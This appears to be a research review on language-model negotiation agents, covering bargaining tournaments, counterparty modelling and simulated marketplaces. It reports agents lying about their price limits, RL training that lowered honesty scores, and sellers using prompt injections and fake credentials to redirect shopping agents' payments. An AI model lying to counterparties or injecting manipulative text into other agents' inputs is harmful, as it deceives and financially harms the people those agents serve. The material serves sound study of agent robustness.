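Gemini-2.5-Flash lost the most as a buyer. Its first counteroffer was typical, cutting the asking price by 37% when the five models ranged from 34% to 40%, but it then gave up 67% of its remaining room in an average round, compared with 47% for o3. Despite these fast concessions, it also had the lowest deal rate, because it tended to leave negotiations early. As a seller, it was about average.

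### Unequal models in consumer sales

Zhu and colleagues ran an earlier tournament with nine models, 50 products (electronics, vehicles and homes) and five buyer budgets, the lowest 20% below the seller's cost. Again o3 was the toughest bargainer, with the largest discounts as a buyer and the smallest as a seller. But this time its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget, so how often a model closes a sale evidently varies between tournaments. The prompts probably explain some of the difference, since Zhu and colleagues gave their agents almost no advice on strategy.

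Zhu and colleagues measured the inequality using 39 sales that seven different pairings had all completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. When DeepSeek-R1 bought from itself, the average discount was 6.1% off retail. It got 17.4% from GPT-3.5, 13.1% from Qwen2.5-7B and 11.3% from Qwen2.5-14B. When those weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, their discounts were between 3.0% and 5.1%. In dollars, the weak sellers received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 would have, and the weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more. A 14% cut in price can reduce profit by far more than 14%, because the seller's cost stays the same.

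Zhu and colleagues conclude that the seller's model matters much more than the buyer's, but this is partly due to the scale they used. A buyer that accepts the retail price from DeepSeek-R1 loses only the 6% discount that a stronger buyer would have won, while a weak seller can be bargained all the way down to its cost. Bergemann and colleagues measured shares of the whole bargaining range and found that the two sides' models mattered about equally. The best and worst buyers were 20 to 29 points apart against the same seller, and the best and worst sellers were 25 to 30 points apart against the same buyer.

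Some overspending required no skill from the seller. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price below their budget instead of continuing to bargain. The average discount was almost nine percentage points larger with the smallest budgets than with the largest, partly because a buyer whose budget is far below retail can only buy at a large discount. Still, a seller that can guess that a buyer has a large budget can expect less resistance.

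### Comparison with rational players

A tournament only ranks models against each other, so even the winner may negotiate badly. In their supply-chain study, Liang and Xu worked out what rational players would do and compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with that. A supplier and a buyer negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The supplier makes each unit for $30, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40. Each extra round reduces the deal's value to each side by a percentage that both know.

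The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after each offer. Rational players would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. Models playing against themselves needed 2.98 rounds, though they agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available profit before counting the cost of delay.

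The models were further from the benchmark in how they divided that profit. An impatient player loses more by waiting, so in theory a patient opponent can take nearly everything. When each round of delay reduced the deal's value by 60% for the buyer and 10% for the seller, a rational buyer would have got about 13% of the profit, but the models gave the buyer 40%. With the rates reversed, a rational buyer would have got 91%, and the models gave it 71%. These more even splits fit the convention of splitting the difference. They also mean that the side with the advantage got less than it could have, and a better-prepared agent might collect the rest.

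### Deals beyond one's own limit

Bergemann and colleagues found that some models agreed to sell to o3 below cost when the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's limit. Each model was the seller in 200 such cases. GPT-4.1 sold below cost in 11.5% of them, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%, Gemini-2.5-Pro in 3.5%, DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5% and o3 in none. As the buyer in all 1,000 cases, o3 exceeded its limit once.

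The averages that Bergemann and colleagues report imply that GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models never made such a sale to any of the other four buyers. Because only the buyer differed, this is the clearest case in either tournament of one model pushing another past its limit. o3 had not practised against any of the sellers, and they made these sales to it even though their prompt instructed them to calculate their gain before each decision.

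It is unclear how o3 got sellers to break their limits. Bergemann and colleagues point to aggressive anchoring, but no seller broke its limit against Gemini-2.5-Pro, which made similar first counteroffers. In the cases with a bargaining range, Gemini-2.5-Pro's first counteroffer cut the asking price by 40% and o3's cut it by 39%. The reason may be that o3 conceded slightly more slowly, or it may be something in o3's messages, which these price measures don't capture.

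Zhu and colleagues also found that violations were more common when the buyer's budget was low. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of cases overall, but in nearly 18.5% when the buyer's budget was below cost. o4-mini did so in only 0.3% of cases overall, all of them with a budget that low.

Other bad deals come from simple miscalculations. In the self-play negotiations of Liang and Xu, at least one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of cases with the weakest tier of models, 0.6% with the middle tier and none with the flagships. Most of these losses fell on buyers that overestimated their revenue. Suppose a buyer resells units at $60 each, expects demand of 80 units, give or take 10, and orders 80. It can't sell more than 80 when demand is high, but it sells fewer when demand is low, so its expected sales are about 76 units, worth $4,560. A buyer that multiplies 80 by $60 gets $4,800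 and might agree to pay $4,700, for an expected loss of about $140.

GPT-4o-mini made many of these mistakes, with one side taking a loss in 36.2% of its negotiations. Qwen2.5-14B had the next highest rate, at 20.0%. Neither is a reasoning model. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only reasoning model in the weakest tier. Both sides ran on the same model, so these losses occurred without a stronger opponent. A counterparty could profit from such mistakes by proposing a high payment and waiting for the model to miscalculate.

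### Capability or bargaining style

Within a family of models, more capable models mostly do better as both buyers and sellers, as we would expect if capability explains who wins. Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones got better prices in both roles. In Liang and Xu's study, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Stronger Claude agents also got better prices than weaker ones when they traded real belongings on behalf of Anthropic's employees.

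Capability predicts much less when the models come from different companies. The next table shows the buyer's share of the surplus when the three flagship models Liang and Xu tested negotiated with each other and with copies of themselves.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

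Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller against every buyer. General ability can hardly explain this, and in self-play all three models captured at least 98% of the available profit. Their reasoning suggests that they had different bargaining habits. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 tended to think about fair splits, and Qwen3-Max as a seller usually added a margin to its cost and made passive counteroffers.

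Liang and Xu conclude that bargaining power depends on the pairing, and they rate Gemini-3-Pro the strongest against other companies' models. But Gemini-3-Pro's average as a buyer includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max's average leaves that seller out because it covers only other companies' models. Qwen3-Max was the better buyer when both faced the same sellers. As in the earlier tournament, the results can be explained by giving each model one fixed strength as a buyer and another as a seller, which here fits all nine results to within three points. A counterparty could therefore learn from a handful of negotiations that Qwen3-Max sells cheaply, probably without training anything.

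Liang and Xu also report that capability accounts for 66% of the explained variation in efficiency but only 8% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, for which patience accounts for 90%. These results are less decisive than they seem, because all the factors together explain only 7% of the total variation in efficiency and 15% in the buyer's share, and the analysis leaves out which company made the model.

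The results for o3, GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini 2.5 models fit both explanations, capability and style. The two best buyers were also the two best sellers, as capability would predict. But Gemini-2.5-Flash was a poor buyer and an average seller, and Gemini-2.5-Pro beat GPT-4.1 from the same opening by conceding more slowly. Bergemann and colleagues separately found that small models roughly doubled their shares of the surplus after training on a stronger model's negotiations, which suggests that style can partly be taught.

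Firmness alone doesn't secure a good price. In the house sale that Shah and colleagues studied, GPT-4o-mini as a seller scored higher than people on a measure of rigidity but still typically ended at its minimum price. Capability seems to matter most for avoiding bad arithmetic and finding a profitable agreement, while a model's habits as a buyer or seller seem to matter more for dividing the profit. Nobody has tested this directly by making a weak model follow o3's sequence of prices.

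Newer models have superseded all those in the Bergemann and Zhu tournaments, so o3's 77% and GPT-4.1's 11.5% are results for models that few people would now choose for this work. The high rates of loss-making contracts also come from old models. Newer models still negotiate unequal prices. Against Zhang and colleagues' scripted opponent, frontier models from spring 2026 closed nearly every feasible deal but captured different amounts of surplus.

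### Other programs and other agent designs

A counterparty can bargain well over a single price without a language model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open language models with two conventional programs in a simulated freight market. One program calculates the offer with the best expected result, and the other imitates the offers of a stronger strategy. The programs did significantly better in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The comparisons were between rivals on the same side of the market, so the programs did not take their extra gains from the language models. The result may not extend to frontier models, because the largest language model tested had 72 billion parameters and one of the nine failed mainly because its answers ran past a 90-second limit.

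Training in isolated negotiations may not prepare a program for a competitive market. In the same study, a program trained only this way found a customer 62% of the time in a balanced market, but only 16% of the time when customers were scarce and it had to compete for them.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulated six countries bargaining over tariffs and trade, with every language-model agent running on GPT-4o-mini. A plain agent averaged 57.1 on an index of its countries' economic health, while an agent with added memory, planning and profiles of its opponents averaged 68.8.

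Kong and colleagues then had the second agent play 20 episodes in a row against one fixed opponent. When the agent carried lessons from one episode to the next, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that forgot everything between episodes also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2. That improvement can't be learning, so only the eight-point difference between the final scores is evidence that practice helped. Even so, the agent may have learned more about the simulated economy rather than about its opponent. Kong and colleagues did not test the practised agent against a new opponent. Countries in this game can also prosper together, so a higher score doesn't mean that the opponent lost anything.

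## Experiments on knowing or deceiving the other side

Rehearsing against a copy of the counterparty's model gives an agent information, which helps only if the agent can turn it into a better deal. A seller might know a buyer's preferences, for example that it will pay up to $100 for a bicycle and cares more about quick delivery than colour. Or it might know how the buyer behaves, for example that it answers any asking price with an offer 20% lower. Rehearsal can reveal how the model behaves, but not the preferences in the real buyer's private instructions.

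### A car sale with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model, negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, colour and warranty. Random weights set how much each term mattered to each side. Each side's score ran from 0, for a contract no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal contract.

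When a negotiation covers several terms, knowing the other side's preferences should help a negotiator. Suppose quick delivery is worth $300 to the buyer and costs the seller $50. A seller that knows this can offer it for an extra $250, which leaves the seller $200 better off and the buyer $50 better off. A seller that tries only to please the buyer will give it away and lose $50.

Cosentino and colleagues gave one side, both or neither a ranked list of the other's preferences. The list came with instructions on how to exploit it, for example by demanding something in return for any item the other side badly needed. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

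| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list to the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, which is too much to be chance, and lowered the seller's by 0.044, which might be chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount (0.070) and the seller lost less (0.016). The scores in a companion experiment cover only completed deals. If these scores do too, the extra failed deals with Qwen cancel the buyer's gain, because score multiplied by deal rate stays at about 0.56 for the buyer and falls from 0.39 to 0.31 for the seller.

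The agents had understood the list. Another model compared the beliefs in their private reasoning with the true weights, and informed agents were right about 70% of the time midway through a negotiation. But sellers used their knowledge to accommodate the buyer. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or interior charged almost the same price as sellers that got their own choice.

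The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told agents that making a deal was important and to seriously consider reasonable offers. But the prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because Qwen buyers received the same instructions and tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1 accommodated the other side in both roles.

In 123 sedan sales, the final price was much more strongly correlated with the first price anyone proposed than with how much either side cared about price. Differences in the seller's cost could explain the results of some of the earlier anchoring tests, but they can't explain this one because the permitted price ranges were the same in every sale. The agents chose their own opening prices, though, so the correlation doesn't establish that the opening price caused the difference in final price.

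Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan a trade before each offer by naming a term to give up, a term to demand in return and a package combining them. When both sides had the preference lists, this raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to efficiency, the point at which neither side can do better without hurting the other. In one example, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each package made sense alone, but the seller's reply undid the buyer's proposal. Because both sides had to plan this way, the experiment doesn't test whether one side would gain by doing it alone.

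The lists did make deals more efficient. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) similarly found that better estimates of preferences led to full agreement more often in multi-party negotiations. Neither result shows that the better-informed side took a larger share.

### Guessing the seller's cost

Buyers in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* did make money by thinking about the other side. The paper's benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine settings. Five involve a single product: a plain sale, a sale in which both sides may deceive, and versions of the deceptive sale with a monopoly, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. The other four repeat the deceptive sales but give the buyer several similar products to choose from.

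The MERIT score adds three measures with roughly equal weights: the buyer's surplus share, how far the price fell from the asking price towards the seller's cost, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. The weights come from a survey in which online workers compared pairs of negotiations. A failed negotiation scores 0, so a buyer scores better by closing a deal at almost any price than by walking away. If a camera costs the seller $400 and the asking price is $550, a buyer that spends its whole $500 budget still scores 1.4 out of a maximum of 3.

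The buyer's profit is easier to interpret. The next table shows the buyer's average saving below budget per attempt, with deal rates in brackets. Each negotiation was over a single product, the average budget was about $300, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was always the seller.

| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | Score formula and cost estimate | Fixed price schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.50 (99.6%) | $30.70 (99.1%) | $25.10 (50.4%) |
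| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.40 (100%) | $24.10 (99.8%) | $6.30 (12.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.10 (99.8%) | $19.60 (99.8%) | $40.60 (67.1%) |

In the middle column, the prompt contained the MERIT formula and an instruction to estimate the seller's cost, so that the buyer could score any possible price. Every buyer earned more. In the last column, a program raised the buyer's offer in equal steps from 50% to 100% of its budget, and the model only supplied the words. Although these offers did not depend on the seller, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned twice as much with them as it did by estimating the cost. The other two buyers earned less because most of their negotiations failed.

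Another prompt, without the formula, told the buyer to consider the seller's probable cost, apparent flexibility and possible reaction to the next offer before each move. With Gemini-1.5-Pro selling single products, this prompt raised GPT-4o's score as a buyer from 1.12 to 1.64, about the same as with the formula (1.61).

The cost estimates didn't have to be accurate to help. The formula prompt told buyers to estimate the cost as low as realistically possible. One buyer assumed a cost of $300, noting that this was probably too low but would help it aim for a good deal. The estimate therefore served partly as an ambitious target, so telling buyers to aim for a lower price might have brought some of the same gain.

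The same study trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to imitate buyers in conversations that people had preferred, taken from the deceptive setting and involving GPT and Gemini models. The trained model was tested in all nine settings against DeepSeek-V3.2, a seller it had not seen in training. With a single product, its average score barely changed, from 1.325 to 1.332. With several products, the score rose from 0.986 to 1.459, almost entirely because the deal rate rose from 65% to 93%. The score per completed deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57.

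This is a limited test of transfer. Eight of the nine settings include deception, so most of the new ones resembled the training data. There is also no matching result against a GPT or Gemini seller, so we can't calculate how much of the gain carried over.

### Ranked preferences and exact numbers

Differences between the agents' tasks may partly explain why the two papers' results differ. A buyer haggling over one price can use an estimate of the seller's cost directly, by refusing to pay much more than that. The car sellers had to work out which concession was worth which demand, and they had only a ranking of the buyer's preferences. Unlike the AgoraBench buyers, they had no formula for scoring a package. The prompts also pushed towards the lowest possible price in AgoraBench and towards agreement in the car sale.

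*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the importance of exact numbers. Models traded two goods, and both traders were given either a ranking of the other's preferences or the exact values. The prompt explained how to calculate each side's gain from any exchange. In markets where the second trader had more room to profit at the first one's expense, exact values helped GPT-6 Sol do so. The second trader gained 11 percentage points of the maximum total gain, and the first lost 22.5. However, GPT-6 Sol is much newer than the models in the car sale, which might explain part of the difference.

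### Knowing the limit and lying about it

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) told some agents the other side's exact price limit. The rest knew only the range it came from. Each of five models negotiated against itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

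Bargaining theory predicts that an agent that knows both sides' limits will take most of the surplus from one that doesn't. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Only buyer knows | Both know | Neither knows | Only seller knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 52% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35% | 56% | 52% | 69% |
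| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 53% | 49% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 50% | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 56% | 40% | 58% |

The side with less information always did better. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed side's more extreme anchor, as a small example could illustrate. The buyer's limit for a bag of rice is between $2.10 and $3.00, and the seller's is between $1.20 and $2.10. Suppose the true limits are $2.55 and $1.65. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's limit might open at $3.00, while one that knows it might open at $2.55. An uninformed buyer might open at $1.20. If both sides are uninformed and split the difference between their opening offers, the price is $2.10 and they share the surplus equally. If only the seller is informed, its lower opening offer reduces the price to about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75% of the surplus.

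Informed agents also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 was given both sides' true limits and rated each side's honesty and credulity in every conversation. On the honesty scale, 0 meant an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 a misleading claim, 2 withholding information without misleading, and 4 being helpful even against the agent's own interest. On the credulity scale, 0 meant ignoring or questioning everything, and 4 meant trusting the other side even against the agent's own interest. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, and the uninformed side averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity.

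The informed agents misled counterparties that seldom challenged them, but still got the smaller share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the agents' claims were not credible enough to move the price, whereas an extreme opening price contains no claim to doubt. But the experiment varied what the agents knew and not whether they were honest, so it can't show that lying is useless. An honest informed agent might have done even worse. In one sale where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it couldn't sell a loaf of bread for less than $2.30, although its limit was $1.32. The buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus.

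AgoraBench offers little evidence that deception improves results either. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports that deal rates rose by 10.6 percentage points when deception was allowed, but nearly all of that increase seems to come from including sales with several products. In single-product sales, the average deal rate was 78.4% in the plain setting and 78.6% in the deceptive one, and the buyer's score rose by only 0.07.

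Knowing the other side's limit does raise a negotiator's earnings under some rules. In another experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, one agent made a single offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When the seller made the offer, giving it the buyer's exact limit raised its earnings with all ten models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When the buyer made the offer, the same information left the seller's earnings unchanged or lower with nine of the ten. In the comparison condition, both sides knew that a profitable deal existed, so the buyer's information changed as well. A seller making a final offer only has to know what the buyer will accept, while a seller in a longer negotiation also has to predict how the buyer will answer each price.

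### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its share of the surplus. They trained a buyer against an unchanged seller, a seller against an unchanged buyer, and a single model that played both roles against itself. They trained each version separately with two methods, so the results below are given as ranges.

When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, as in its training, the trained buyer's share rose by 34 to 37 percentage points and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the trained seller's share rose by 18 to 31 points and its honesty score fell by 0.44 to 0.72. The more aggressive of the two trained sellers charged more than the buyer's limit on average, so the untrained buyers lost money. But it closed so few deals that it earned less than the milder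 seller.

The reward did not take lying into account. Training mostly changed the models' prices, while their messages stayed bland. In a sale of salt, a seller trained in both roles opened by suggesting "a mutually agreeable deal" and asked $7.00 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17. They settled at $6.50. The judge gave this seller 0 for honesty, so the trained models' lower honesty scores may partly reflect extreme prices rather than false statements.

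Training one model in both roles also reduced what the two sides earned together. When only the buyer knew the other's limit, two trained copies captured 83% of the available surplus, compared with 90% for the untrained model. The largest loss, 14 percentage points, came when the trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit. A higher price only moves money from buyer to seller, so these losses came from negotiations that ended without a deal.

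### Preferences and behaviour

The car sale tested knowledge of preferences almost in isolation, because the agents learned what the other side wanted but not how it would respond to a particular package. Rehearsal mainly teaches an agent how its counterparty responds, so the agents' failure to profit in the car sale is little evidence of whether rehearsal helps. In AgoraBench, the prompt without the formula covered the seller's flexibility and likely reaction as well as its cost, so the gain can't be attributed to the cost estimate alone.

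A test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They tell the agent a scripted opponent's price limit, urgency and bargaining stance, then compare the agent's earnings with those of a calculated best strategy. They treat the remaining gap as a failure to act on what the agent knows. But the best strategy also uses the script's rules for answering offers, which the agent hasn't seen, so part of the gap may come from not knowing those rules.

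An agent may be able to learn something about another agent's behaviour without any practice. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models told which model they were dealing with could adapt their answers to that model's presumed preferences. This would help only if the presumptions were right, and a seller still wouldn't know how far a particular buyer will raise its offer.

*Used Car Salesbots?* provides the best evidence here that training helps buyers more when they know the seller's limit. Training raised their shares by 10 to 14 percentage points when they didn't know the limit and by 22 to 37 points when they did. It seems to have taught them to use information that untrained models had failed to take advantage of. Some of the difference may be due to the buyers always knowing the limit during training. The gains could also be specific to the seller in these tests, which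 was the same untrained model the buyers had practised against.

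## Simulated marketplaces with manipulative sellers

In most experiments so far, a buyer faced a single seller and could only haggle or leave. A marketplace should protect the buyer by offering other sellers, but it also gives a dishonest seller another way to profit, by winning the sale from a better rival. Since 2025, researchers have filled simulated marketplaces with language-model agents to see how easily this happens. The dishonest sellers in these tests had not practised against the buyers. Researchers wrote the sellers' lies by hand, or the sellers' models improvised them.

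### From search to payment in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft released in October 2025, in which each customer and business has its own agent.

Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent writes a search query and gets back a list of restaurants with names and short descriptions supplied by the businesses. It messages the restaurants that look promising to ask about dishes, prices and amenities. Each restaurant's agent has the restaurant's menu, answers questions and can send an order proposal listing items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it, and may pay as soon as the first one arrives.

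The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another, all of them invented. The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Only some of the businesses offer everything that a given customer wants. Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the requested items. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average, the meal is worth $22 to the customer, who gains $12 by paying $10 at a suitable restaurant. If the customer requires live music and the restaurant has none, the same $10 meal is worth nothing and the customer loses $10. Choosing the wrong business therefore costs the customer far more than paying a slightly high price.

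When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest total utility possible. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. A seller might exploit this without lying, by flooding the results with irrelevant listings, but the experiments did not test this.

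### Lies in a business's description

To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues changed the description a business shows in search results. In one version the business claimed awards and certificates it did not have, in another it invented reviews and customer numbers, and in a third it warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. The other two versions were prompt injections. The basic one aimed to make the agent choose that business whatever else was available, and the strong one used false emergencies to try to scare the agent away from competitors.

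Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash also resisted them well, except that the strong injection had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. There, honest businesses apparently received an average of 1.6 of a possible 3 payments.

Prompt injection often redirected every payment from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) and Qwen3-4B (a small open model from Alibaba) to the manipulative business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid that business more often when it made up credentials or reviews. Qwen3-14B, another Alibaba model, rarely managed to pay any business, so its low payments to the manipulative one don't show that it resisted manipulation.

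A chart caption on Microsoft's web page summarising the *Magentic Marketplace* paper describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini-2.5-Flash. The chart has bars for GPT-4o but not GPT-4.1, so the caption probably names the wrong model.

These results count payments but not what the customers lost. A customer steered to a restaurant that meets every requirement loses little or nothing, while one steered to an unsuitable restaurant loses the whole price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) uses a more informative measure of a marketing cue's effect, the extra price that the cue can offset. If a badge lets a seller charge $3 more without losing the sale, the badge is worth $3. The paper reports that shopping agents respond to some cues more than others, and that different models partly share this pattern.

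Hand-written text worked against models from two companies, which is good evidence of a general weakness. Sonnet 4.5's resistance is harder to interpret, because a seller that refined its text by trial and error might find wording that works on Sonnet too. A negotiator could also put an injection in its messages, which the target has to read.

### The advantage of replying first

Bansal and colleagues ran two tests of whether order affects agents' choices. In the first, three identical businesses appeared in different positions in the search results. Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the last business listed 57.1% of the time with restaurants and 66.7% with contractors.

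The second test looked at the order in which proposals arrived. Microsoft's web page gives these rates:

| Customer's model | Accepted first proposal | Accepted second | Accepted third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Across both kinds of business, the models that completed purchases accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage for replying quickly, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold in their weakest case, in which GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

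The rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so they probably come from only about 15 choices per model. If so, GPT-4.1 took the first contractor nine times and the third twice. An agent choosing among three proposals at random would take the first at least nine times in about 3% of such tests, so GPT-4.1 probably did favour early proposals, but the size of its preference is very uncertain. With 15 choices, a ratio cannot exceed 14 unless one of the proposals is never accepted.

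It is also unclear how much the habit of accepting the first proposal harmed customers. It does no harm when the proposals are equally good. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash received the three best matches, they did better than a rule that picks at random among fully suitable businesses, which would be hard without sometimes comparing prices. The habit should do the most harm when a bad business replies quickly, and any business can do that without knowing anything about the customer's model.

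### Early acceptance as a habit and as a product of the rules

The market's rules clearly contribute to early acceptance, because proposals arrive one at a time and an agent can pay for the first one it receives. But the rules don't require this, and the utility formula has no penalty for waiting, so an ideal agent would hear from every business it had contacted before paying.

The two order tests suggest that the main problem is that proposals arrive one at a time, since list order had little effect on Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but both nearly always accepted the first proposal to arrive. Holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them together might remove most of the advantage of arriving first.

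No one seems to have rerun Microsoft's proposal test on newer models, but two studies from September 2026 come close. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) showed 28 models two or three New York hotels side by side, then repeated each task with the order changed. Five small or older models, including Mistral 7B and two 8-billion-parameter Llamas, took the first-listed hotel in 88% to 100% of tasks. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to what the hotels offered, although one still took the first-listed hotel about 81% of the time. Showing options together therefore helps most models but does not remove the bias from all of them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* also found a strong preference for the first option.

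The other study is better evidence that models tend to stop early. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) set no limit on how long agents could browse its nine simulated shopping sites. Each task had one best product. Each site had a neutral version and a version that steered customers towards randomly chosen products using eight common commercial techniques, such as sponsored placement, hidden fees and claims of scarcity. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of the neutral tasks and 17.3% of the steered ones.

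Li and colleagues also moved one inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 attempts and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. On a site with 2,112 products across 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest model in the study, found the best product in 90% of neutral attempts. With steering, it never found the best product, and in all 50 attempts it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable one.

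More reasoning reduced the effect of steering. On one of the smaller sites with steering, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 90.0% at its high one. On the 88-page site, high reasoning alone was not enough. When Li and colleagues also had the agent establish what the customer wanted before browsing and check its decision before buying, its success rate rose from 0% to 80%.

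Many models seem to share a habit of accepting early, and a market's rules determine how much harm this does. An agent's owner can partly correct the habit with a better procedure, but anyone who controls what the agent sees first can exploit it. In Li and colleagues' test, such steering worked on all five model families, though it harmed some much more than others.

### Sellers that can choose to cheat

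In Magentic Marketplace, the researchers decided which businesses lied in their descriptions. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) let sellers choose whether to lie. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller decided whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

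The prices were fixed at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. High-quality goods cost $4 to make and were worth $12 to the buyer, while low-quality ones cost $2 and were worth $4. That gives these payoffs per item:

| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |

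A seller could spend $18 on production in each round, enough to make nine fakes for a total profit of $54 or four genuine high-quality items for a total profit of $16. Buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller interested only in profit would have sold only fakes in every round.

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warranty that put $8 of their money at risk on each item they advertised as high quality. The buyer could challenge a false claim for $1, and a successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. The next table shows the average results over five runs of each version.

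| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine high-quality items sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality items sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

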